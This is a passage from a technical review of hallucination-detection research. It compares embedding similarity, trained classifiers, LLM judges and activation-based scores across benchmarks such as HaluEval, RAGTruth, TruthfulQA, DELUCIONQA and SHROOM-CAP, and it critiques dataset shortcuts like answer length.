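Other researchers have found HaluEval easier than RAGTruth, the opposite of the December 2025 result. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors on the question-answering parts of both datasets, though none that compares embeddings. A version of Mistral-7B that they trained on labelled examples had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval and 0.671 on RAGTruth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge, had 0.825 and 0.617. Chen and colleagues conclude that hallucinations written on request are easier to detect than those that arise naturally.

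Comparing the two datasets by F1 is misleading because F1 depends on how common hallucinations are. Half of the HaluEval answers are hallucinated, but only about 18% of the RAGTruth test answers are, judging from the published precision, coverage and accuracy. The false positive rates in this table are calculated from the same figures.

| Detector | HaluEval, coverage | HaluEval, false positive rate | RAGTruth, coverage | RAGTruth, false positive rate |
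|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral-7B | 99% | 0.1% | 70% | 9% |
| LLM judge | 87% | 24% | 86% | 21% |
| LLM judge, optimised prompt | 90% | 24% | 96% | 36% |
| SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model | 85% | 10% | 94% | 77% |

The basic judge performed about equally well on the two datasets. Its F1 is lower on RAGTruth almost entirely because that dataset has a smaller share of hallucinations. Only the trained detector and SelfCheckGPT did clearly worse on RAGTruth. SelfCheckGPT had 94% coverage and a 77% false positive rate there, only somewhat better than the embedding detector. With the optimised prompt, the judge reached similar coverage with less than half as many false alarms.

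The trained detector probably did so well on HaluEval because it learned to recognize how ChatGPT writes when asked for a false answer. Chen and colleagues plotted embeddings of the examples from an NLI model and found that HaluEval's hallucinations were separate from the right answers, while RAGTruth's were mixed in with them. When the two groups are separate, a classifier can learn where the false answers lie without checking them against a document. Cosine similarity can't use that pattern because it measures only how close the answer is to the source document. This may be why a dataset that is almost trivial for a trained detector can be impossible for an untrained one that uses embeddings.

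Detectors that use a language model's activations show the same gap. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports an AUROC of essentially 1.0 on HaluEval and about 0.83 on RAGTruth. Model size made little difference. The best scores of seven models on RAGTruth ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837, although the largest model had 18 times as many parameters as the smallest.

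Detectors can rely on shortcuts in datasets of natural errors, too. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that much of leading detectors' performance on RAGTruth comes from a spurious correlation in the data. When the researchers corrected for it, the detectors did no better than simple linear classifiers trained on activations. All the methods performed close to chance on out-of-domain data.

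A detector could do better than chance on RAGTruth just by recognizing the type of task. According to Niu and colleagues' counts, 69% of the business descriptions contain hallucinations, compared with about 30% of the summaries and answers to questions. A detector that gave every business description a high score and everything else a low one would have an AUROC of about 0.68 on the whole corpus without checking any claims. That is higher than the estimated 0.63 for the December 2025 detector, so results on RAGTruth are more informative when researchers report each task separately.

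Detectors can also use answer length as a shortcut, unless the dataset controls for it. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched hallucinated and faithful answers by length, so that a classifier using only length had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53, close to chance. HaluEval's false answers are not controlled in this way. The paper then tested scores based on a model's uncertainty. These scores separated hallucinated from faithful answers less well on 875 natural RAGTruth answers than on the controlled ones, but combining them still gave better results than chance for every model.

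### More evidence on cosine similarity, and a small alternative

The closest thing to a second test of cosine similarity in 2026 also had a poor result, but it is harder to interpret. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, had Llama-2-7B answer questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that couldn't be answered from the passages. On 5,000 test answers, cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.41, compared with 0.86 for the best detector trained on the model's activations. Elsewhere, the paper uses embeddings to compare answers with reference answers, so the cosine score probably measured that rather than similarity to the passages. The labels came from another language model, Mistral-7B, which also labelled the answers used to train the activation detectors.

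An AUROC of 0.41 could also mean that Salehmohamed and colleagues counted high similarity as a sign of hallucination. Reversing the score would give 0.59, still a weak result. A baseline that compared the words of the texts scored about the same, 0.42, so the encoder may not have been the main problem.

Longer sources probably make comparison even harder. Chen and colleagues built a dataset, TRIVIA+, with sources of up to 94,000 characters, while RAGTruth's question-answering sources average about 1,300. Every detector they tested on TRIVIA+ did worse when the source exceeded 5,000 characters. The LLM judge's F1 fell from 0.712 on sources shorter than 1,000 characters to 0.621 on the longest ones, and the trained detector's fell from 0.725 to 0.504. An embedding detector would also have to represent a long document in one vector, or split it up and find the right part.

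A RAG system can also check its answers with a small model instead of an LLM judge. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that runs entirely on a group's own computers, so sending answers to a commercial judge would defeat its purpose. The assistant uses MiniCheck, a model with fewer than a billion parameters that reads a claim and a passage together and decides whether the passage supports the claim. On RAGTruth, MiniCheck reached an AUROC of 0.950 for question answering but only 0.708 and 0.723 for the other two tasks, and the whole test had just 120 responses. The paper therefore treats the check as valid only for question answering.

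## False answers in nine subject areas: which errors embeddings can see

In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Marín (2026) reports that cosine similarity reached an AUROC of 0.941 on HaluEval, the benchmark where the December 2025 detector flagged every faithful answer. Marín argues that HaluEval makes detection look much easier than it is, and that embeddings can't detect some errors at all. The main evidence is a set of 212 questions in nine subject areas, each with a true and a false answer. Most of the paper's tests compare an answer with the question instead of a source, and they check for factual errors, so they provide only indirect evidence about source comparison.

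### Shared wording and truth

Encoders learn to give similar vectors to texts that occur in similar contexts. Marín traces this idea to the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, who in the 1950s studied words through the contexts in which they appear. Neither claimed that context reveals whether a statement is true. For example, Canberra and Sydney are both Australian cities that appear in text about Australian politics, and either would be a plausible answer to a question about the country's capital. The two answers therefore have similar embeddings, and this similarity doesn't show which one is correct.

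This explains why the two vectors should be close, but a detector might still be able to separate them. Writers use the word "capital" with Canberra far more often than with Sydney, so the contexts carry some information about which answer is true. Training can also move the vectors further apart, as it did for small edits in the multilingual encoder tests. Marín acknowledges that there is still no formal proof for all encoders of this type.

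### Three kinds of error

Marín distinguishes three kinds of error by where the answer's embedding should lie.

An unfaithful answer stays close to the question and doesn't use the supplied document. For example, if a user asks what notice period a contract sets, the model might reply that notice periods depend on the contract, which only repeats the question's terms.

A confabulation brings in material from another subject. In one of Marín's examples, the answer says that FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, stands for "Federal Department of Inflation Control". Inflation control is a different subject from deposit insurance, so the answer's embedding should lie away from those of plausible answers.

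A factual error has the right subject and form but a wrong detail. An answer might say the FDIC insures deposits up to $500,000 when the limit is $250,000. Marín expects embeddings to miss errors like this.

For unfaithful answers, Marín uses a ratio from an earlier paper, *Semantic Grounding Index* (2025):

ratio = θ(answer, question) / θ(answer, source)

Here θ is the angle between two embeddings. If an answer has a cosine of 0.50 with the question and 0.87 with the source, the angles are about 60° and 30°, and the ratio is 2. If the cosines are swapped, the ratio is 0.5, which suggests that the answer stayed close to the question and made little use of the source.

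The ratio isn't very informative when the question and source are close together. If they are 10° apart and the answer is 50° from the source, the answer must be between 40° and 60° from the question. The ratio then lies between 0.8 and 1.2, whatever the answer says. The HaluEval results fit this, with an AUROC of 0.72 for the third of examples with the smallest angle between question and source, and 0.83 for the third with the largest.

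For confabulations, Marín uses a score that needs no source. It compares the direction from the question's embedding to the answer's with the average direction in a set of verified question-and-answer pairs. An answer that points in a different direction counts as suspect. On ExpertQA, where specialists had marked inaccurate claims in their own fields, this score had an AUROC of about 0.70, while an NLI classifier had 0.45. On the GPT-3 biographies in WikiBio, it trailed NLI by 0.13.

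Marín attributes the WikiBio result to the dataset's mix of confabulations and factual errors. That may be right, but the labels don't separate the two kinds, so the explanation remains untested. It also risks being circular. If a confabulation is an error that moves the embedding and a factual error is one that doesn't, then embeddings will detect the first and miss the second by definition. For a fair test, someone needs to read and sort the errors before any encoder scores them.

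### The 212 pairs

One person wrote a false answer to each of the 212 questions, which cover medicine, law, finance, science, programming and other areas. Marín then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for plausible false answers to the same questions and added 500 pairs from HaluEval for comparison. An encoder gets a pair right if the true answer has a higher cosine similarity to the question than the false one does, so guessing would get 50% right.

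| Encoder | Pairs right, false answers by a person | Pairs right, false answers by Claude | Pairs right, HaluEval | True–false cosine, by a person | True–false cosine, HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 69.3% | 72.6% | 95.4% | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 78.3% | 75.9% | 97.2% | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 71.7% | 73.1% | 96.6% | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| gte-small | 69.3% | 73.6% | 88.4% | 0.92 | 0.78 |

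All four encoders did much better on HaluEval than on the new set. The true and false answers to a question were, on average, far more similar in the new set (last two columns). An NLI classifier also struggled with the new set, getting only 57.5% of the person's pairs right.

In an earlier set of 142 pairs, Marín took the true answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a person write the false ones, so differences in writing style could have helped the encoders tell them apart and inflated the results. The encoders did about as well on false answers written by Claude, which suggests that the change of writer matters little.

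The paired test is easier than real detection, where a user sees one answer and has no true one to compare it with. Suppose the true and false answers to one question have cosines of 0.80 and 0.76, and those to another have 0.62 and 0.58. The encoder ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold works for both questions because the false answer to the first scores higher than the true answer to the second. In Marín's person-written pairs, the average gap between true and false answers was only 0.01 to 0.05, depending on the encoder. If scores vary between questions by more than that, which seems likely, detection of single answers would be well below 69% to 78%. Marín doesn't report an AUROC for cosine similarity on these pairs, which would have measured how well it detects single false answers.

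### Fixed forms and explanations

The results differed widely between subject areas, which the average doesn't show. The true answer was closer to the question in 56.9% of pairs in areas where answers follow a template, and in 87.8% of pairs in areas where answers explain something.

Errors are hard to detect from embeddings when right and false answers share a template, as in some programming questions. Suppose a question asks how to sort products in a database from most to least expensive. The right line of code ends in "ORDER BY price DESC" and the false one in "ORDER BY price ASC". The rest of the line is the same and dominates both embeddings. Answers that say the bridge opened in 1932 or 1952 pose a similar problem.

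False explanations tend to use words from another subject. One of Marín's examples is the claim that hemoglobin regulates body temperature, when it actually carries oxygen. A question about blood has more in common with an answer about oxygen than with one about temperature, so comparing embeddings can help detect the error.

The gap between 56.9% and 87.8% is too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain. Marín doesn't list which of the nine areas count as template-like, and several have fewer than 15 pairs, too few to draw conclusions about any one subject. The person who wrote the false answers was also not an expert in these fields. A non-expert may invent a clumsy mechanism for hemoglobin where a doctor or a language model would make a subtler mistake, which would make explanatory subjects look easier than they are. All the questions are in English, so the study can't show whether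 embeddings would detect the same errors in Bengali or Yoruba.

### TruthfulQA: the false answers look better

TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions, with true and false answers written by people. *Semantic Grounding Index* gives the example of the seasons, which many people believe come from changes in the Earth's distance from the Sun, though the tilt of the Earth's axis causes them. The true and false answers are both about the seasons, so Marín treats the false answers in TruthfulQA as factual errors and predicts that embeddings won't detect them.

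| Method | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| NLI classifier | 0.311 |
| Cosine similarity of question and answer | 0.365 |
| Direction score, tested on held-out questions | 0.535 |
| Classifier trained on the embeddings | 0.731 |

Cosine similarity did worse than guessing because the false answers tended to lie closer to the questions than the true answers did. Reversing the score would raise its AUROC to 0.635, but that would make sense only to someone who already knew that the wrong answers were popular misconceptions. The effect also varies between tests. In the 2025 paper, the angle between question and answer had an AUROC of 0.478, close to chance.

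The way people write true answers to such questions probably contributes. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, examined the 790 answer pairs in the current two-answer version of TruthfulQA. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and in no false ones. If someone asks what happens after a supposedly unlucky event, the true answer "nothing happens" has little in common with the question, while the false answer repeats the superstition and so stays on the question's theme.

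The trained classifier's AUROC of 0.731 seems to contradict Marín's claim, because it suggests that embeddings contain information about truth. Marín attributes the result to style, since the true answers tend to be longer and more hedged. Namjoo and colleagues' results largely support this explanation. They trained a classifier on six surface features of an answer, such as its number of words, negations and hedges, without including the question. Its AUROC was 0.715, almost the same as the embedding classifier's. However, it relied mainly on negation. Removing the two negation features lowered the AUROC to 0.592, while removing hedging or word count alone made almost no difference.

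Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether classifiers trained on TruthfulQA embeddings from nine models, some encoders and some ordinary language models, could recognise true answers in other data. The classifier using BGE-large, an English encoder, chose the true answer in only 34% of 131 new pairs whose false answers had the negations and hedges typical of TruthfulQA's true ones. It chose correctly in 65% of 131 neutral factual pairs, on which the nine classifiers' accuracy ranged from 53% to 68%.

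That is modestly better than guessing, and embeddings may contain a little information about truth, but the neutral pairs can't show that an encoder separates true from false by content. The classifier with only the six surface features got 60% of these pairs right, and 68% after training on a version of TruthfulQA with fewer giveaways, so the pairs must contain some giveaways of their own.

### Why two studies disagree about HaluEval

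Cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.941 on HaluEval in Marín's study but was useless in Sinha's experiment with retrieved documents (*The Semantic Illusion*, 2025). This is partly because Marín compared the answer with the question, while Sinha compared it with the document.

*Semantic Grounding Index* measured both distances on HaluEval with five encoders. Correct and false answers differed by 1.39 to 1.62 standard deviations in their distance from the question, but by only 0.38 to 0.45 in their distance from the source. If the scores follow bell curves, this gives AUROCs of about 0.84 to 0.87 for the question and 0.61 to 0.62 for the source. Distance from the source was therefore a weak signal in this study too.

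Sinha reports that the combined discrepancy score averaged 0.332 for hallucinated answers and 0.302 for faithful ones, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56. The AUROC estimated earlier from one threshold was 0.38, so the bell-curve assumption fits these scores poorly, but neither value is good enough for a usable detector.

A second disagreement is harder to explain because it is between Marín's two papers. In the 2025 paper, HaluEval's false answers were closer to the question than the right ones, but in the 2026 paper the right answers were closer in 88% to 97% of pairs. Two of the four encoders in the 2026 paper are smaller versions of ones tested in 2025, but the other two, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, were tested in both papers and gave opposite results.

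The 2026 figures look more doubtful. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the right and false answers to the same HaluEval question had an average cosine of only 0.11, about what unrelated texts would have. But HaluEval's pairs include "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70", or "Conservative" and "Labour Party", which should be much more alike. The program may have paired the wrong texts. The 2026 paper also lists three ratio results for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 that the 2025 paper reports as averages over all five encoders, so at least some of the 2026 rows are mislabeled.

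### Answer length as a giveaway

The length of HaluEval's answers could explain much of the 2025 result. Li and colleagues had set a limit for false answers of about five words longer than the right ones, but ChatGPT often exceeded it. Namjoo and colleagues found that the false answers average 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3. For example, the right answer to a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 is the single word "Conservative". An eleven-word false answer would have room to repeat that the man opened the centre, which would bring its embedding closer to the question's, whichever party it named.

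Long answers may also lie closer to the source, since a one-word answer has little in common with any passage. The 2025 paper doesn't make clear which group was closer to the source, but its ratio had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.82, below the estimate for distance from the question alone. Dividing by the distance from the source would lower the AUROC if the false answers were closer to both texts.

Researchers noticed the difference in length soon after HaluEval appeared. *Chainpoll* (2023), which introduced another hallucination detector, left HaluEval out of its tests because the false answers didn't represent natural ones. It reports that 90% of the right answers have fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. A program that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would catch 95% of the false answers and wrongly flag 10% of the right ones. When Sinha's embedding detector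 caught about the same share of false answers, it flagged all the right ones. The length-based program would classify about 92% of a balanced set correctly, while Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged 62.6% of the answers correctly.

With all six surface features, Namjoo and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval, higher than Marín's 0.941 for cosine similarity. Their classifier had no access to the question or the document, so a high score on HaluEval is poor evidence that a detector checks anything against a source. The same applies to other benchmarks that reuse HaluEval's answers. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval, and the six features reached 0.971 on those.

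*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers also tended to be longer when they weren't written on request. It examined ordinary answers from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to three sets of factual questions, and used another language model to judge which were correct. When the models were given five example answers, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. A detector that mostly responds to length would therefore still be of some use on ordinary answers, though much less than its results on HaluEval suggest.

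## Car manuals, definitions and finance: moving a detector to new kinds of text

People who set up a detector on one kind of text often want to use it on another. The encoder may represent the new text's specialist terms badly, or the scores may shift so that the old threshold gives wrong results. Published tests offer better evidence for shifting scores than for badly represented terms, partly because few run the same detector on both general and specialist text.

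### A car manual, sentence by sentence

Sadat, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built *DELUCIONQA*, an early test of this kind, from the car manual for the 2023 Jeep Gladiator. They collected 913 questions that an owner might ask, retrieved passages from the manual in four ways and had ChatGPT answer from the passages. Crowd workers then marked whether the passages supported each sentence of the answer. Of the 2,038 answers, 738 had at least one unsupported sentence and so counted as hallucinated. For example, ChatGPT told owners they could activate the voice system by saying "Hey Chrysler", a command that doesn't exist.

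The detector uses the small English encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to compare each sentence of the answer with every retrieved sentence. A sentence counts as supported if its cosine similarity with at least one retrieved sentence is above 0.6, and the detector flags the whole answer if any sentence is unsupported. Longer answers are therefore more likely to trigger false alarms. If the detector wrongly rejected 5% of supported sentences, independently of each other, it would flag 23% of faithful answers with five sentences.

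Cosine similarity works badly when one sentence says much more than the other. Suppose a sentence in the manual covers three unrelated points, each with equal weight in its embedding, and a sentence in the answer correctly repeats one of them. In a simplified space with one dimension for each point, the embeddings are (1, 1, 1)/√3 and (1, 0, 0), and their cosine is 1/√3, or 0.58. The detector would flag the answer even though the manual supports it. It would also flag an answer sentence that combines three sentences from the manual, because its cosine with each is only 0.58.

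A second rule avoids this by counting shared words. A program lines up the two sentences, adds up the words in the phrases they share and divides by the length of the shorter sentence, so extra material in the longer one doesn't lower the ratio. It ignores very short phrases to avoid matches on words like "the". Two sentences match if the ratio exceeds 0.1, a threshold so lenient that one shared phrase is usually enough. A sentence that copied the manual's wording but changed the range of the key fob from 66 feet to 660 would pass.

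A third rule flags an answer if more than a fifth of its keywords are missing from the passages. The table shows the results on 671 test answers. The coverage and false positive rates follow from the published F1 scores.

| Rule | F1, hallucinated answers | F1, faithful answers | Coverage | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 63.8 | 73.6 | 72% | 32% |
| Word overlap | 63.9 | 78.3 | 64% | 22% |
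| Missing keywords | 31.2 | 74.3 | 23% | 13% |

Sadat and colleagues conclude that word overlap works better, because the manual has many cases where one sentence corresponds to several. But it also caught fewer hallucinations. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the two rules correspond to AUROCs of about 0.77 and 0.79, so most of the difference could come from the choice of thresholds.

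Combining the two rules did not improve the results. The combined rule accepts a sentence that passes either test, and the paper lists its tuned thresholds as 0.1 for cosine similarity and 0.9 for word overlap. With a cosine threshold of 0.1, nearly every sentence would pass. But the combined rule's scores on the tuning data are identical to those of word overlap alone, so the paper probably lists the thresholds in the wrong order. If the cosine threshold was 0.9, the embeddings had almost no influence on the combined rule.

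Sadat and colleagues didn't test their rules on general text, so it is unclear how much the specialist subject hurt detection. They tuned the thresholds on other questions about the same manual. Their AUROC of about 0.77 is higher than the 0.63 estimated for the December 2025 detector on RAGTruth, so car vocabulary did not make embeddings useless. Their method may have done better because it matched individual sentences, while the other detector compared whole answers with whole documents.

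### One cut-off for translations, definitions and paraphrases

In a competition at the 2024 SemEval workshop, teams had to identify hallucinations in translations, paraphrases and word definitions written by models. Fallah, Gooran and colleagues (2024), in *SLPL SHROOM at SemEval2024 Task 06*, used LaBSE and flagged any output with a cosine similarity below 0.5, whatever the task. They compared paraphrases with the source sentence, but translations and definitions with a reference answer, so only the paraphrase task tests comparison with a source.

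The competition had one track in which teams knew which model had written each output and another in which they didn't. The table gives accuracy in both tracks and the correlation between each detector's scores and the share of annotators who saw a hallucination. Zephyr and Mistral, language models with 7 billion parameters each, rated from 1 to 5 how well the reference text supported the output.

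| Detector | Accuracy, model known | Accuracy, model unknown | Correlation, model known | Correlation, model unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier | 0.777 | 0.780 | 0.661 | 0.689 |
| LaBSE, cut-off 0.5 | 0.706 | 0.658 | 0.426 | 0.464 |
| Zephyr | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.370 | 0.423 |
| Mistral | 0.630 | 0.568 | 0.213 | 0.183 |

The NLI classifier was clearly best. LaBSE did about as well as Zephyr, which is roughly 14 times as large. Fallah and colleagues also had one language model judge the comments of two others, but this did slightly worse than Zephyr alone. They don't break the results down by task, so we can't tell whether LaBSE did worse on definitions than on translations.

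The fixed cut-off probably lowered LaBSE's accuracy. Fallah and colleagues treat 1 minus the cosine as the probability of a hallucination, but a cosine of 0.5 doesn't mean that an output has a 50% chance of being hallucinated. In the same competition, Iordanidou, Maslaris and Arampatzis (2024), in *DUTh at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, trained classifiers to decide from LaBSE's similarity whether an output was hallucinated. Their accuracy was 0.744 with the model known and 0.737 with the model unknown, compared with 0.706 and 0.658 for the fixed cut-off. The correlations, at 0.428 and 0.430, were no better overall, which suggests that the classifiers improved the decisions but not the ranking, as one would expect if the cut-off was in the wrong place. The comparison is rough, because Iordanidou and colleagues simplified the texts before embedding them, and Fallah and colleagues report results on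 trial data rather than the final test set.

A decision rule learned on one task also worked fairly well on the others. Iordanidou and colleagues trained one rule on the German–English translations from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* and another on the competition's own unlabelled outputs, which they sorted into two groups by similarity. With T5, another encoder, the rule trained on translations had an accuracy of 0.745 when the model was unknown and 0.737 when it was known. The rule trained on the competition's data had accuracies of 0.744 and 0.755, respectively.

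### General encoders on financial text

In finance, researchers have built a benchmark for encoders but have not used it to test hallucination detection. *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?* (2024) and *FinMTEB* (2025) present a finance-only version of MTEB, a general benchmark. Its seven types of task include sorting texts into categories, grouping similar sentences and deciding whether two texts belong to the same class.

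These tasks can show whether an encoder represents financial language well enough to organise it. They reveal less about small errors, such as a summary that turns a 4% rise in profits into a fall. Further training on financial text may help with unfamiliar terms, but it wouldn't alone make an encoder sensitive to such a change. OmniSONAR's training on near-copies addressed that problem, but not for finance in particular.

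### Correcting for a shift between subjects

Scores can shift between subjects even when the language and the model stay the same. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2025), Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues examined scores taken from a language model's internal states. Their 550 questions had numerical answers and covered multiplication, the years of historical events and how many times a word appears in a list. They put a right or wrong number into a fixed sentence and ran the text through Llama 3.1 8B as if the model had written it.

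One of the scores, the hidden score, measures how widely the model's vectors for the m tokens of a text spread out:

HS = (1/m) Σ log λᵢ

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between every pair of token vectors. Higher scores are supposed to indicate hallucinations. A second score, matrix entropy, measures how evenly the eigenvalues are distributed. A third, the attention score, measures how much each token attends to itself.

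To correct for the shift between subjects, Yeats and colleagues compare each answer with altered copies of itself:

1. They find the number given in the answer.
2. They make six copies of the response, adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to that number.
3. They run the original and the copies through the model and calculate the score f for each.
4. They subtract the mean μ of the copies' scores from the original's score and divide by the copies' standard deviation σ:

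f* = (f − μ) / σ

Suppose a correct multiplication scores 3.0, while its copies average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its normalised score is −5. If a correct history answer scores 13.0 and its copies average 14.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its normalised score is also −5. A single threshold can therefore suit both subjects if it is applied to the normalised scores, but not if it is applied to the raw scores.

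The table shows AUROC for the smallest errors, such as a product off by less than ten or a count off by one. The mixed set contains 225 questions, split roughly equally among the three subjects.

| Score | Multiplication | History | Counting | Mixed | Mixed, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
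| Attention score | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

Normalising raised AUROC on the mixed set by 34 points for the attention score and about 40 for the other two. Aligning scores across subjects can't explain the whole gain, because AUROC on the mixed set after normalising is higher than the raw AUROC on any single subject. The comparison with close alternatives must also add information. It suits these errors unusually well because every wrong count is off by exactly one, so its copies always include the right answer.

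Gross errors were easy to detect on the mixed set without correction. When the response answered a question from a different subject, the raw hidden score had an AUROC of 0.94 and the attention score had one of 0.96.

The same steps could be applied to cosine similarity between a source and an output, though Yeats and colleagues did not test this. For the answer "The bridge opened in 1952", a program would create copies with other years and check whether the original was closer to the source than the copies were. All the versions share a language, subject and length, so a shift that affects them equally would cancel out.

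However, this works only if the encoder responds to the altered detail. On xsim++, which involves a similar comparison, LaBSE failed on few German sentences but on nearly all Manipuri ones, so normalising might help in German but would probably do little in Manipuri. Normalising could also hide gross hallucinations, because changing a number in an output about the wrong subject hardly affects its distance from the source. A detector would therefore still need the raw cosine. For anything other than simple numerical answers, another program would have to find the details worth changing and propose plausible alternatives.

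### Scientific answers in nine languages

*Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing an unfamiliar subject and low-resource languages together. It is based on 293 award-winning English papers on language technology. Annotators wrote 100 questions about the papers in each of nine languages and checked the answers of 16 open language models. Five of the languages count as high-resource (English, French, Hindi, Italian and Spanish) and four as low-resource (Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam and Telugu).

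The models received only the paper's title and sometimes the start of its abstract. The labels therefore record factual errors about a paper, which may differ from hallucinations relative to the text in the prompt. Each of the four low-resource languages had only one annotator, so there is no measure of how reliable those labels are.

Sinha and colleagues first tried six existing detectors without further training. These included an NLI classifier, but none simply compared embeddings. The best had an overall macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, of only 0.459. The way they handled long papers may have contributed to the low scores. They split each paper into passages, ran the detector on each one and kept the highest probability of hallucination, so a correct answer supported by one passage could be flagged because the others didn't support it. Giving three of the detectors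 only the relevant section raised macro-F1 in some cases, by up to 0.157, but lowered it slightly in one.

The data then became the basis of a shared task, which Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025) describe in *SHROOM-CAP*. Teams received labelled examples in the five high-resource languages. They did not learn which other languages the test included until it began.

In *Scalar_NITK at SHROOM-CAP*, Anjali R and Anand Kumar M (2025) describe the entry closest to embedding comparison. They split the English abstract into chunks, retrieved the most relevant ones and used a multilingual version of the E5 encoder to measure their cosine similarity to the question and answer. A classifier combined these similarities with NLI scores, word overlap and text lengths. Ionov, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025, *SmurfCat at SHROOM-CAP*) did best in most languages. They instead retrieved passages from the full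 papers and trained language models to judge the answers.

The table gives their official macro-F1 for factual errors after the extended final phase. It also gives the score for flagging every answer, which can be used to calculate the share of wrong answers.

| Language | Wrong answers | Flag everything | Random labels | Anjali R and Anand Kumar M | Ionov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
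| English | 88% | 0.467 | 0.415 | 0.467 | 0.863 |
| Spanish | 67% | 0.401 | 0.515 | 0.481 | 0.788 |
| French | 84% | 0.456 | 0.447 | 0.552 | 0.860 |
| Hindi | 91% | 0.476 | 0.412 | 0.615 | 0.836 |
| Italian | 33% | 0.250 | 0.486 | 0.587 | 0.872 |
| Bengali | 98% | 0.496 | 0.365 | 0.493 | 0.704 |
| Gujarati | 51% | 0.337 | 0.475 | 0.356 | 0.641 |
| Malayalam | 56% | 0.358 | 0.543 | 0.365 | 0.649 |
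| Telugu | 53% | 0.347 | 0.501 | 0.353 | 0.716 |

In all four low-resource languages, the entry with embeddings scored almost the same as a program that flags everything. It probably did flag nearly everything, which would fit a large score shift. Word overlap may be partly responsible, since even a correct answer in Telugu shares few words with an English abstract. Hindi answers have the same disadvantage, but the classifier had labelled Hindi examples to learn from and did better in that language. An unfamiliar language can't be the whole explanation, because the entry's English score also matches the score from flagging everything.

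Anjali R and Anand Kumar M don't report how well cosine similarity worked alone, and no other team does either. The task also doesn't include everyday text in the same languages. No test yet shows, therefore, how much worse an embedding detector does when both the language and the subject are unfamiliar than when only one is. Using abstracts causes another problem, because many correct answers must depend on details found only in the body of the paper.

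Sinha and colleagues describe Bengali as particularly challenging, but its scores are hard to interpret because only about 13 of the 798 answers were correct. If a detector flagged all the wrong answers and passed six of the 13 correct ones, its macro-F1 would be 0.81. Passing a seventh would raise it to 0.85. The organisers also report a statistically significant gap between high-resource and low-resource languages across 1,571 submissions, but one team made 1,514 of them, so the submissions are far from independent.

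Other kinds of detector also performed poorly in the new languages. Ionov and colleagues trained a multilingual classifier that reads the question, answer and retrieved passages together. Trained on only the original examples, it scored 0.34 in Gujarati, 0.36 in Malayalam and 0.35 in Telugu, again about the same as flagging everything. Adding machine-translated examples raised these scores to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.44, so the classifier had evidently stopped flagging everything, but it still scored slightly below random labels. The entry described in *"AGI" team at SHROOM-CAP* took second place in Gujarati with 0.511, not far above the 0.475 for random labels.

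A stronger language model helped in some of these languages without any training on the task. Ionov and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the abstract and retrieved passages and asked it to find errors. It scored 0.83 in Hindi, 0.65 in Telugu and 0.64 in Bengali, but only 0.53 in Malayalam and 0.36 in Gujarati. The Gujarati result may be unreliable, because Ionov and colleagues report a score of 0.82 for their trained judge in that language, but the official score is 0.641.
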